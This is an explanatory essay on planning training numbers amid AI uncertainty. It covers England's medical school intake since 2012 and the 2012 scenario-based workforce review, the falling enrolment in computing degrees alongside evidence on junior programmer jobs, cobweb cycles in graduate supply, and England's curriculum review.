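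Training can also change while the number of places stays the same. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns that trainees who see the AI's answer first may never develop the judgement to overrule it. Wu suggests that they read each scan before seeing the AI's opinion. Radiologists trained this way would be useful in hospitals with advanced AI and in those with none, but the method would not help them if hospitals stopped needing people to check the AI.

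The case for adding training places also depends on what AI will do. The ACR cites a federal estimate that in 2038 the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs, so a productivity gain of about 11% would close the gap. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist, co-founded a company whose AI writes the conclusions of radiology reports and is meant to save close to an hour per shift. Saving an hour of a nine-hour shift would raise productivity by 12.5%.

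## Medical school places in England, 2012 to 2026

Hinton's advice concerned one specialty, but ministers in England limit medical school admissions, which affects every specialty. Since 2012 they have cut the number of places, raised it by about a quarter, promised to double it and then stopped committing to doing so. The cut, which lasted for five intakes, followed a careful attempt to plan for several possible futures.

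The Centre for Workforce Intelligence, an agency working for the Department of Health, described that attempt in *A strategic review of the future healthcare workforce* (2012). Its earlier forecasts of doctor numbers ran only to 2020 and counted only people already working or training. Students who started in 2013 would not become consultants until about 2025 at the earliest, so the Centre extended its forecasts to 2040. Its method, now known as robust workforce planning, was new to health care and applies the idea of robust decision-making to a single workforce.

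### Four futures for English medicine

The first step was horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments that could change how many doctors England needs. The Centre interviewed 44 people from medicine and dentistry. Participants in a workshop on the medical workforce then listed about 200 forces, from genetic screening to tuition fees, and sorted them into five groups.

The second step was to write scenarios. The participants judged three of the groups predictable enough to include in every scenario: better-informed patients, changes in who delivers care and where, and the declining appeal of a medical career. They judged two others both important and hard to predict. One was whether people who live longer would also stay healthy for longer (compression of morbidity) or spend more years ill. The other was whether the economy would support spending on health care and medical research.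 Combining two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios.

The third step was to put numbers on the scenarios. The Centre used a Delphi panel, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. For the medical and dental scenarios together, 58 people each spent two to four hours estimating how conditions would change by 2040, and the Centre used their median answers. Its model of demand has four parts:

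demand for doctors = population × need × service ÷ productivity

Need is the amount of illness in a population of a given age and sex, and service is the amount of care the National Health Service (NHS) plans to provide for it. Productivity is the amount of care each doctor delivers. For hospital doctors in scenario 3, the panel's figures of 1.27 for population, 1.25 for need and 1.15 for service multiply to 1.83, an increase of 83%. The table gives the same calculation for every scenario, leaving out a separate adjustment for how much doctors work.

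| Scenario | Older people | Money for health and research | Demand for general practitioners (GPs) by 2040 | Demand for hospital doctors by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthier | More | +95% | +74% |
| 2 | Healthier | Less | +63% | +42% |
| 3 | Sicker | More | +104% | +83% |
| 4 | Sicker | Less | +83% | +71% |
| Baseline: population change only | | | +33% | +27% |

The Centre forecast supply with a stock-and-flow model, which tracks the number of people at each stage, such as medical school or general practice, and the number who move between stages each year. The number of consultants next year, for example, is this year's number, plus those who finish training or return to work, minus those who leave. The model started with 39,088 consultants in 2011. The Centre assumed that 2% of those under 54 would leave each year, and that 44% of men would leave at 65. It had no data on GPs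 and consultants arriving from outside the English system, so it set both numbers to zero.

### What the tests found

If nothing else changed, the number of GPs would rise by 29% and the number of hospital doctors by 64% by 2040. In all four scenarios, there were too few GPs, while hospital doctors were in surplus for about two decades before rising demand began to catch up.

In the fourth step, policy analysis, the Centre changed one input at a time and ran the model again. Giving general practice half of all entry-level specialist training posts reduced the GP shortage but did not end it. Having doctors retire two years later eased the GP shortage but increased the surplus of hospital doctors. Lengthening GP training to four years caused supply to drop suddenly and take years to recover.

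The Centre also tested cuts of 1%, 2% and 5% in medical student numbers and found they had little effect. It concluded that changing student numbers is not the best way to close a gap between supply and demand, because persuading doctors to stay, bringing back those who have left or raising productivity works sooner.

Money also influenced the decision. The Centre projected that the health budget in 2040 could pay for 41% more staff, with a range of 17% to 69%, while the total number of GPs and hospital doctors was on course to rise by 48%.

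The review group that the Centre advised recommended a 2% cut in intake from 2013, with a new review every three years. The government made the cut, which removed about 120 of some 6,200 places a year. By 2040 that would mean roughly 2,000 fewer GPs and consultants out of about 110,000, before allowing for students who would have dropped out anyway. The cut would have caused little regret in any of the four scenarios because it would have changed so little, and a future review could easily reverse it.

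### From a small cut to a promise to double

In October 2016 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, announced up to 1,500 extra places a year from 2018, so that England would rely less on doctors from abroad. The expansion was 12 times the size of the cut. The first students admitted under the cut were then in their fourth year, so the cut's effects on the NHS can't have prompted the expansion.

A much larger expansion followed in June 2023, under Rishi Sunak's government. NHS England's *Record recruitment and reform to boost patient care* (2023) announced that medical school places would double to 15,000 by 2031, GP training places would rise by half to 6,000, and training places for adult nurses would almost double. NHS England warned that without action the health service could be short of up to 360,000 staff by 2037.

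Doubling medical school places could do little to reduce consultant shortages by 2036/37. Students who entered in 2024, the first year of extra places, can become consultants in 2036 at the earliest, and those who enter in 2031 can do so in 2043. The 2023 plan nevertheless projected 49% more consultants by 2036/37. Nearly all of them would have to come from abroad or from people who were already medical students or doctors in 2023. The plan projected only 4% more fully qualified GPs, although the shortage of GPs had been one of the clearest findings in 2012.

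The expansion soon fell behind. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported 205 additional places for 2024/25 and 350 for 2025/26, a total of 555 out of the roughly 7,500 needed. An even pace would have required about 1,900 by then, but the plan was to start slowly, and Pulse thought the shortfall was smaller than some newspapers had claimed.

The BMJ's *Medical schools* later found that the 2025/26 and 2026/27 intakes were far below the planned path unless extra international students were counted. *The missing medical students* (2026), a summary of the BMJ article by the communist party CPBML, reported 670 of those extra students and no increase in government-funded places. The government would no longer commit to 15,000 places. Some medical schools that had opened in expectation of more students were at risk of collapse.

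Katie Petty-Saphon, who runs the Medical Schools Council, told Times Higher Education that doubling medical school places had never been possible because there aren't enough clinical academics, the doctors who also teach in universities (*The UK's expansion of medical training is on life support*). The National Audit Office had criticised NHS England for not checking whether the expansion was feasible. A university that opens a medical school because of a government target takes on buildings and staff that it can't easily give up when the target changes.

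### What AI has to do with the lower forecast

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised a new workforce plan. Its broader programme for the health service, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future*, appeared in July 2025. According to Wonkhe's *How Labour’s 10 Year Health Plan for England joins up*, the programme's main message for universities was that the NHS will have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected. Staff numbers may still rise from today's level. The 2023 plan aimed for 60% more staff by 2037, a target the government rejects as unworkable.

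According to the Health Foundation, a health think tank, ministers expect to manage with fewer staff partly by changing the mix of skills within teams and partly by using technology, including AI, to free up staff time. They also plan to treat more patients outside hospital. The best-known example of AI is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, which saves time on paperwork but still needs a doctor in the room. The government has not published how many posts it expects AI to save, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lower forecast depends on it.

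A rough calculation shows how much the three changes may have to achieve together. Suppose ministers want staff numbers to grow by 30% over about 15 years, half the 60% in the 2023 plan, while patients receive as much care as under that plan. Each worker must then deliver 1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23 times as much care as the plan assumed, which takes an extra 1.4% a year. The plan already counted on productivity growth of 1.5 to 2% a year, so the total is about 3 to 3.4%. In 2012 the Centre thought 2.2% was at the high end of what was likely. The 30% is hypothetical, and a smaller cut in staff growth would require less productivity growth.

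### The objections, and the government's answer

The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, complained in *Reforms to the NHS* (2025) that the assumptions about staff were still unclear. The King's Fund, a health think tank, did not object to planning for new technology, but wanted ministers to commit to reviewing and adjusting the plan every two years because technology and the population will change. In October 2026 the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which analyses public spending, made a more general objection in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* (Harvey-Rich, 2026), arguing that the government should concentrate on the ambitious efficiency plans departments already have before adding new ones.

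The government argues that the old forecast was worse. It said that the 2023 plan "did little more than extrapolate from past trends", as the Health Foundation reports, and called the future the plan described "fiction". Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told Parliament that technology would bring "big productivity gains in the system" that had not been available before, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan* (2025). The government also promised to revise the workforce plan every two years, as the King's Fund wanted.

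Streeting was right that past trends are a poor guide if the technology is new, but that doesn't show which way the forecast should move. New technology can also create work, for example by finding more illness to treat. The promise of regular revision is the stronger part of the government's answer, though it helps less with consultants than with other staff. If AI saves less time than ministers expect and they find out in 2031, they can hire more support staff within about a year, but the first extra consultants from an expanded medical school would arrive in the mid-2040s. Until then ministers would have to recruit abroad, though they want to cut overseas recruitment to 10% of new staff by 2035.

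### Still no plan in December 2026

The government has missed every date it set for the new workforce plan. It first promised publication in summer 2025, then in the autumn, then in spring 2026. After the Financial Times saw a draft in May 2026, there were calls for a pause. The draft argued that better technology and more care outside hospital meant that staff numbers need not grow nearly as fast as in the 2023 plan.

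In July the health secretary, James Murray, told a parliamentary committee that work on the refreshed NHS workforce plan was "largely done" but would not commit to publishing the plan before the summer recess. His most senior official said possible political change had affected the timing, because the prime minister had stepped down the month before, according to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*. Yvette Cooper replaced Murray on 20 July (Marshall, 2026, The Pharmaceutical Journal).

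On 28 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of productivity and AI in the NHS, "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin". Pye's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that he also promised £140 million for British AI companies whose products the NHS will use. The order is odd, because officials had nearly finished a plan that relies on productivity gains before the chancellor asked how large those gains could be. PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported on 3 December that the plan was expected in the new year. Given the delay, ministers could wait for the review's findings, or at least publish what would happen to staffing if the gains were half as large.

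Medical schools have to recruit without knowing how many students the government will pay for. Students who apply in autumn 2026 will start in 2027 and become consultants in about 2040, by which time the NHS will probably have had several more workforce plans.

### Did the 2012 method fail?

The Centre's forecast for GPs held up well. England had fewer fully qualified GPs in 2023 than in 2015, although its population had grown. The Centre's forecast that a surplus of hospital doctors would last about two decades in every scenario is harder to defend, because by 2023 NHS England was planning for 49% more consultants. That plan doesn't prove there was a shortage, since NHS England may have wanted too many.

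Governments also ignored much of what the Centre had found. Ministers have since made student numbers a central part of policy, although the Centre had said they were a weak tool. It had also urged the NHS to steer more trainees into general practice, but the 2023 plan expected almost no growth in that field. Better use of the findings would not have fixed the main weakness, which was the choice of scenarios.

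The most serious gap was productivity. The participants treated technology as part of the background to every future. In their story for scenario 2, new diagnostic tools from abroad let less specialised staff deliver care at lower cost, but the panel's numbers for that scenario included no productivity growth. Nor did the baseline or scenario 4. The Centre called this assumption unrealistic. It ran an extra test with growth of 0.8% a year, the lowest of four rates used by the official budget forecaster, and found that even this would hold back demand substantially.

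The next table extends that test to the forecaster's central rate of 2.2% and shows how demand for hospital doctors would change from 2012 to 2040.

| Scenario | No productivity growth | 0.8% a year | 2.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +74% | +39% | −6% |
| 2 | +42% | +14% | −23% |
| 3 | +83% | +46% | −1% |
| 4 | +71% | +37% | −7% |

With no productivity growth, demand in the highest scenario is 41 percentage points above demand in the lowest. Raising productivity growth from zero to 2.2% changes demand by 65 to 84 points, depending on the scenario. The workshop had built its four scenarios around two uncertainties and left out productivity growth, which has a larger effect. The supply of hospital doctors was on course to rise by 64%, which is within the range in the first column but above every figure in the other two. Because the four scenarios agreed, the results looked more robust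 than they were.

The Centre also assumed that no consultants or GPs would arrive from abroad, so it couldn't test what would happen if foreign recruitment rose or collapsed, which is the problem Hunt's expansion was meant to address. It tested only cuts in student numbers. Any of the policies ministers later chose, from 1,500 extra places to doubling, would have been a useful fourth or fifth test.

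The method was therefore sound, but the Centre tested it on too narrow a set of futures, and governments then ignored some of its better advice. A wider set would have supported making small, reversible changes in intake and monitoring how much care each doctor delivers. The proposal for three-yearly reviews was already consistent with this approach. A wider set would not have given ministers a single target, because a range from −23% to +83% can't justify one.

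The same test would be worth running on the plan due in 2027. It could keep the scenarios for ageing and funding, and add one in which AI only reduces paperwork, one in which it also does much of the diagnosis, and one in which it finds so much more illness that demand for doctors rises. If the number of medical school places looks right in only one of these scenarios, ministers will know which assumptions the plan depends on.

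### Midwives in Belgium

Belgium has used the same method for midwifery, a smaller profession. Its planners normally forecast the health workforce by extending past trends. In 2019 they asked the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, a public research body, to write alternative scenarios for the profession. The researchers did the first two steps, horizon scanning and scenario writing, through two online surveys and five workshops, and left the modelling to the planners.

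The exercise produced three scenarios. In the first, which is close to the present system, gynaecologists lead the care of pregnant women. In the second, midwives lead it in hospitals. In the third, midwives and family doctors provide most of it outside hospital. Each scenario needs a different number of midwives even if the number of births is the same, which planners couldn't see from a trend line.

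The three Belgian scenarios are partly choices that a government can make, through its rules on payment and on who may do what, whereas the English scenarios described conditions that ministers could not control. A Belgian minister who prefers midwife-led care can plan for the second scenario and also help to bring it about. The minister would still need to test each of the three ways of organising care to see how the number of midwives should change if births fell sharply or midwives left the profession early.

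## Computing degrees before and after AI coding tools

In most countries applicants decide how popular computing degrees become, and governments mainly try to persuade them, whereas English ministers set the number of medical students. In the 2010s the advice was to learn to code. Code.org, an American charity backed by technology companies, launched in 2013 and warned that by 2020 the United States would have 1.4 million computing jobs and only 400,000 computer science students to fill them. In 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $4 billion to expand computer science teaching in schools. Congress did not provide it, but in 2017 President Trump told the Department of Education to spend at least $200 million a year on science and technology teaching, with an emphasis on computing. England made programming compulsory from age five in 2014, and the first children taught it throughout school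 will leave in 2027.

Code.org's comparison left out programmers with other degrees or none, so it exaggerated the shortage. Students who acted on the comparison early still did well, because those who enrolled in 2016 graduated in 2020, shortly before a hiring boom. Students who enrolled in 2020 graduated in 2024 into a much weaker market.

### Enrolment up to autumn 2026

In the UK, the number of people accepted onto computer science courses rose from 20,420 in 2011 to 30,090 in 2020, according to the Engineering Council's *Students turn to technology with university choices, new UCAS data shows*. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 seems to have increased demand at first. In July 2023 UCAS, the university admissions service, announced a record 94,870 applications to computing courses from 18-year-olds, a third more than in 2021. The head of the professional body for IT said teenagers knew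 AI would change the world and wanted a say in it.

By 2025 applications were falling, and BCS (2025) reported a 10% drop after five years of growth. In the United States, computing enrolment at four-year colleges fell 8.1% in autumn 2025, and enrolment in computer science alone fell 11.2%, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. Computer science fell from the fourth-largest undergraduate major to the sixth in one year, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

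The decline then got faster. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell 8.4% in spring 2026, and the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a 12.4% fall that autumn. Combined with the 8.1% fall the previous autumn, this implies that four-year colleges lost about a fifth of their computing students in two years (0.919 × 0.876 = 0.805).

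The number of graduates was still rising. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows 83 North American departments that award doctorates. Their figures show how far degrees lag behind entry:

| Computer science at 83 departments | 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New majors | 20,664 | −12.9% |
| All bachelor's students | 122,555 | −4.1% |
| Bachelor's degrees awarded | 32,266 (a record) | +12.8% |

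The number of new majors peaked at 23,712 in 2024, and that class will graduate in about 2028. Some will drop out or change subject. Among American students who started a bachelor's degree in 2024, 85% of computer science majors were still enrolled the following autumn, the lowest share of the ten largest majors.

Some of the fall comes from students choosing neighbouring subjects instead. The Computing Research Association found that new bachelor's majors across all computing fields rose 1.2% in 2025. By that autumn, nearly 80,000 Americans were studying data science or data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. In the UK, BCS reported that 9% fewer 18-year-olds started computing degrees in 2025, while acceptances to AI degrees, for all ages, grew 42% to 1,165. AI does not explain all of the 26% fall in master's students in the US, part of which the Computing Research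 Association attributes to visa problems.

Entries for the main American school exam in programming fell about 17% between 2024 and 2026, according to the newsletter Tech Unpacked. In England, however, A-level computing entries rose from 19,796 in 2025 to 20,009 in 2026, according to the National Centre for Computing Education's *A Level exam results 2026* (2026). Many British teenagers are therefore still studying the subject at 18 but choosing something else at university.

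### What happened to young programmers' jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has hurt young programmers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. Across all occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, a figure revised to 16% in a later version of the paper. Pay had hardly changed, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

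The 13% comes from comparisons within the same company. If a bank cuts all its staff by 5% because borrowing has become more expensive, its junior programmers and junior cleaners are cut equally, so the comparison cancels out the effect. But it doesn't cancel out cuts that fall mainly on software projects, which expensive borrowing can also cause.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) reached a similar result using CVs and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors and only slightly because more left. However, companies that had already decided to keep their staff small may be more likely to adopt AI.

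For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found almost no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time. These results don't contradict a fall in American junior hiring, because the survey covered people who already had jobs, and an average over all ages can hide a loss among the youngest. But they are strong evidence that AI had not reduced work for programmers in general by 2024.

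In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used the American government's monthly household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall for older workers.

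### Interest rates and over-hiring

Software hiring fell before any AI tool could have caused it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made investors less willing to fund companies whose profits were years away. Job postings for software developers on Indeed peaked that year and were well below that peak by November, when ChatGPT came out. Three weeks earlier, Meta had cut 11,000 jobs, and Mark Zuckerberg admitted that he had expanded the company too much during the pandemic.

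Over-hiring alone does not explain the payroll data well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded technology companies, and they saw the same pattern among young customer service staff, whom technology companies did not hire in such numbers. A general slump would also have hurt experienced developers more than the records show. But companies that want to shrink often stop recruiting graduates first because it is cheaper than dismissing people, and that would concentrate losses among the young even without AI.

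Most likely, interest rates and over-hiring caused the first part of the fall and AI has contributed to the failure to recover, though no study measures how much each contributed. The payroll figures in the first version end in July 2025, well before AI could reliably do the three-hour tasks that Todd reports for April 2026, so they probably understate how much AI can now affect junior hiring.

The right policy for a ministry depends on what caused the slump in hiring junior programmers. If interest rates caused it, the slump will end, and a country that closed its computing courses will then be short of programmers. If AI is doing the juniors' work, smaller classes are the right response. Both explanations predict the same numbers for 2026, so a ministry can't use those numbers to tell which is right.

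### The cobweb cycle

Computing has already been through one bust. The number of new computer science majors at American universities that award doctorates began to fall as the dot-com bubble burst, and it halved, from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (Schaffhauser, 2008). The small cohort that started in 2007 graduated in 2011, near the beginning of the 15-year boom that is now ending.

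Economists call this pattern a cobweb cycle. Shortages and gluts alternate because students choose degrees based on current wages but graduate years later. In a hypothetical country, 10,000 people a year graduate in computing and start on €40,000. In 2027 demand jumps, and employers will pay €50,000 for the same number of graduates. Every extra 1,000 graduates lowers starting pay by €2,000, and every extra €1,000 of starting pay attracts 400 more students.

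| Cohort | Pay when they enrol | Graduates | Pay when they graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols 2027, graduates 2031 | €50,000 | 14,000 | €42,000 |
| Enrols 2031, graduates 2035 | €42,000 | 10,800 | €48,400 |

The market would balance at about 12,200 graduates earning €45,600 each. The class of 2031, which enrolled in 2027, is too large and earns €8,000 less than it expected. Pay stays at €50,000 until 2031, so students who enrol in 2028, 2029 and 2030 also overestimate what they will earn. The class of 2035 is too small.

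The swings shrink in this example because each error is 80% as large as the last. If an extra €1,000 attracted more than 500 students, the swings would grow. AI adds a shock that the cobweb model doesn't contain. If AI made employers willing to pay €10,000 less from 2030, the 14,000 graduates of 2031 would start on €32,000, and no later shortage would restore their pay.

### Whether students look ahead

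In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), Richard Freeman used American data from the decades after the Second World War. He found that first-year enrolment in engineering rose and fell with engineers' starting salaries, and that large graduating classes then pushed those salaries down. Together, these effects produce a cobweb cycle because the second comes four years after the first.

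Ryoo and Rosen (2004) also studied engineers, in *The Engineering Labor Market*. They agreed with earlier work that enrolment responds strongly to pay, but disagreed about what students know. In their model, students respond to the earnings they expect over a career, and the model fitted the data well without assuming that students make systematic forecasting errors. They attributed most of the swings to changes in demand, such as cuts in research spending, that students could not have foreseen.

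A student who understood the cobweb cycle could also profit from it. In the invented country, a student who enrolled in 2031 despite the €42,000 salary would earn €48,400 after graduating. If enough students did this, the cycle would disappear.

The two theories are hard to tell apart because current salaries usually predict future ones fairly well, so both theories predict high enrollment when pay is high. They differ on policy. If Freeman is right, a government can help by publishing forecasts of how many students will graduate, or by funding more places in a slump. If Ryoo and Rosen are right, students have already used that information, and a ministry can do better than they do only if it forecasts demand better, which no ministry has shown it can do for AI.

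The recent figures partly support each side. Entry to American computer science peaked in 2024, two years after hiring did, which suggests students were responding to old news about jobs. British applications set their record in 2023, eight months after Meta's redundancies. But forecasts seem to have contributed to the falls in 2025 and 2026. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports research in which AI had influenced the university choices of nearly a quarter of international school students, and school leaders described growing anxiety about "useless degrees".

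Students who try to anticipate the job market can still misjudge it. *30 June Deadline 2026* (Jordan and Grant, 2026) reports that British applications to computing had fallen by 10,210 in a year, while those to engineering had risen by 38,260. *What to expect for results day and Clearing 2026* (Smart and Richards, 2026) reports an 11% rise in applications to mathematics, which students would probably not have chosen if they were avoiding what AI does best. The rush into engineering may itself be the start of a cobweb cycle of shortage and surplus, since most of those students will graduate at about the same time, from 2029 onwards.

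The British decline may also be slowing. *UCAS 2026/27 application data provides clarity on expected recruitment outcomes*, by the financial advisers QMPF, puts computing applications 14.2% below their 2024 level. After a 10% fall in 2025, that implies a further fall of about 5% in 2026, if both figures cover the same applicants.

### A planner who sees only half of what AI does

In a cobweb model, students make a mistake by not anticipating what other students will do. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) describes a mistake that one planner could make alone. AI tutors make some skills easier to teach, and workplace AI makes some skills less valuable. If these are the same skills, as in Peterson's example of programming, a school that follows its test results will spend more time teaching what employers are about to stop paying for.

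In the model, a planner divides each student's time *T* between skill A, which is routine, and skill B, which is not. As AI spreads through the economy, it also spreads through schools. It raises the return to an hour spent teaching A more than the return to an hour on B, but it lowers the wage for A without lowering the wage for B. A "naive" planner values skills at the wages from before AI spread, while an "informed" planner uses the wages that will apply afterwards. The mismatch is the difference between the hours the two planners give to A, as a share of *T*. It starts at zero, and Peterson proves that it grows as AI spreads.

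An invented case with 100 hours shows what drives the result. Suppose that a student's level in each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and that the two skills pay the same. Both planners then split the time 50:50. AI now makes teaching A 20% more productive. The naive planner gives A 59 hours. The informed planner's answer depends on wages:

| Fall in the wage for A | Naive planner: hours on A | Informed planner: hours on A | Mismatch |
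|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 54 | 5% |
| 30% | 59 | 41 | 18% |

When the wage falls by 10%, the informed planner also teaches more of A than before, because students learn 20% more per hour and lose only 10% in pay. Only the larger fall justifies teaching less of A. Peterson rules out the 10% case by assuming that the loss at work outweighs the gain in teaching. The model therefore shows what follows if AI devalues a skill more than it helps people learn it, but does not establish whether this is true of programming.

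Peterson adds skills that no employer pays for directly, such as persistence. Students build these skills by struggling with hard problems, and AI tutors reduce that struggle. Including these skills makes the informed planner move further from A and makes the naive planner's mistake worse. Another extension covers skills that AI devalues only at intermediate levels. For example, basic coding may become more useful to everybody and advanced coding may keep its value while intermediate coding loses it. A planner who trains students only to the intermediate level would then leave them worst off.

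The evidence that the two effects fall on the same skills comes from a small pilot survey. Peterson asked a convenience sample of 20 educators to each rate how far AI would improve the teaching of eight randomly chosen skills. Their ratings covered 90 of the 194 skills listed. Peterson also used a language model to rank the skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.377, which means that in roughly 69% of pairs of skills, the one that educators think AI will help more with teaching is also the one the model ranks as more replaceable.

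This correlation is weak evidence for designing a curriculum. Twenty people rating eight skills each give at most 160 ratings, fewer than two per skill, so replacing one or two educators could change many of the scores. Neither list measures outcomes in classrooms or jobs. Educators and language models may share the belief that AI is good at procedural work, which would produce the correlation even if they were wrong. Peterson extended the comparison to all 194 skills by using a language model to help fill in the 104 missing ratings, and the correlation fell to 0.295. He calls the evidence suggestive and uses it only to motivate his model.

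The model is still a useful warning to governments that buy AI tutors, because a quick improvement in programming results is evidence about the tutors but not about the demand for programmers.

### Degrees whose earnings lead shrinks

Even before generative AI, graduates in applied technical subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large earnings lead over other graduates, but it shrank quickly. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), Deming and Noray used American job adverts from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers changed the skills they asked for, and found the fastest change in technology jobs. As new tools replace the ones graduates learned, experience is worth less than in slower-changing jobs, and many graduates move to occupations that change less. An early version of the paper estimated that they lose more than half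 of their earnings lead in the first ten years after college.

This affects how a government should value such a degree. In an invented example, computing graduates earn €12,000 a year more than others when they start work. The lead falls steadily to €6,000 after ten years and then stays there, adding up to €270,000 over a 40-year career. An official who measures the lead after three years, when it is €10,200, and assumes it lasts will expect €408,000, about 50% too much. Earnings tests based on the first few years of work will therefore overstate the value of applied courses.

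AI may be changing when in their careers computing graduates have an advantage. In Deming and Noray's data, young workers had the advantage because they knew the newest tools. In the payroll data, employment is falling for young developers but not for experienced ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained on the job. If so, the early advantage that made computing degrees attractive will disappear first, and any later advantage will depend on whether graduates can still get the junior jobs in which people become experienced.

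Governments can respond by spreading the subsidy over a career. If a place on a computing degree costs the state €40,000, a ministry could spend €30,000 on a shorter degree that keeps the mathematics and the theory of computing, which change slowly. It could hold back €10,000 for each graduate to spend on a course at 30 or 35, when the tools they first learned are out of date. Universities would lose income immediately and probably resist. The later courses would also have to do more for earnings than the American training vouchers did.

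Loans that graduates repay as a share of their income suit a degree with a large early earnings lead, because the state recovers much of its money while the lead lasts. They also protect graduates who can't find a first job, with the state bearing the loss. A fall in repayments from recent computing graduates would give a ministry an early sign, based on everyone who borrowed, that junior jobs might not be coming back.

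## England's new school curriculum and the case for general skills

The UK government leaves students to choose their degrees, but it sets a national curriculum for pupils in England aged five to 16. It last rewrote that curriculum for 2014, when programming became compulsory. In July 2024 ministers asked Becky Francis, a professor of education, to lead the Curriculum and Assessment Review, which would look at what schools teach and how they examine it. Francis and a panel of experts published *Building a world-class curriculum for all* in November 2025. That month the government accepted every recommendation about subjects for pupils under 16.

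### The timetable to 2028 and beyond

In the UK's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025), ministers promised to publish the final curriculum by spring 2027, which would give schools four terms to prepare before teaching it from September 2028. The review panel had suggested phasing it in, but ministers chose to start every subject at once, partly because a mixture of old and new courses can confuse teachers and pupils.

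The timetable has since slipped. In June 2026 the education minister Georgia Gould told Parliament that a public consultation would open in September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum* (2026). Tes' *National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'* (2026) reports that the Department for Education missed that date and that school leaders complained. The consultation opened on 30 November and runs until 7 February 2027, according to the department's *Education for all* (2026). The department now plans to publish the final version in summer 2027, but teaching is still due to start in September 2028, so schools will have about three terms to prepare.

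New versions of GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16, will follow in phases from September 2029. New A levels, the main academic exams at 18, are due to start in 2031, so the first pupils to take them will leave school in 2033, almost eight years after the review.

A child who starts school in September 2028, usually at age four, will leave in 2042. Kokotajlo sees a better than even chance that AI will have overtaken every human expert by the end of 2028, the end of that child's first term. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, the year the child takes GCSEs. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, when the child would be 23.

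### What pupils will learn about AI

Pupils will learn how algorithms and AI-generated content shape the information they see, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026). Primary pupils will practise recognising misleading content, and secondary pupils will study bias. The government has also promised lessons on using data to solve problems.

Computing will be the main subject for digital literacy, but other subjects will also contribute. In English, pupils will learn to spot emotive language and study short-lived texts such as blog and social media posts. Citizenship, which will become compulsory in primary schools, will cover media literacy. The history curriculum will put more emphasis on judging evidence and sources.

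In February 2026 the department asked BCS, the professional body for IT, to lead the drafting of the computing curriculum, according to Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026). Digital literacy and creative work now have their own strand beside programming and algorithms, according to Digital Schoolhouse's newsletter, *The Playful Classroom* (Gareth, 2026). Digital Schoolhouse, which teaches computing through play and belongs to the video games industry's trade body, has reasons to welcome the change.

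A broader computing GCSE will replace the one in computer science, keeping programming and adding data, AI and the making of digital products. Only pupils who choose it will benefit, and Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026) reports that entries for the current exam fell in 2026. Girls make up about 23% of those who take the current exam.

Ministers have not set how often they will revise the curriculum. They agreed with the panel that teachers need stability between full reviews, but pointed out that any government can start a new one. They will "consider how best" to make light updates in between, especially in computing. The new curriculum will arrive fourteen years after the 2014 one. If the next gap is as long, a child who starts school in 2028 will leave a few months before the replacement is taught.

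### The argument for general skills

Most of the new curriculum is general. The American automation commission argued for teaching general skills first and job-specific ones later, and its case is stronger here because nobody knows which occupations will need people in 2042.

The government also argues that pupils make sense of new ideas by using what they already know, and that skills such as critical thinking develop best within a subject. On this view, pupils learn to weigh evidence by studying history or science, and a separate course in thinking would give them little subject matter to practise on.

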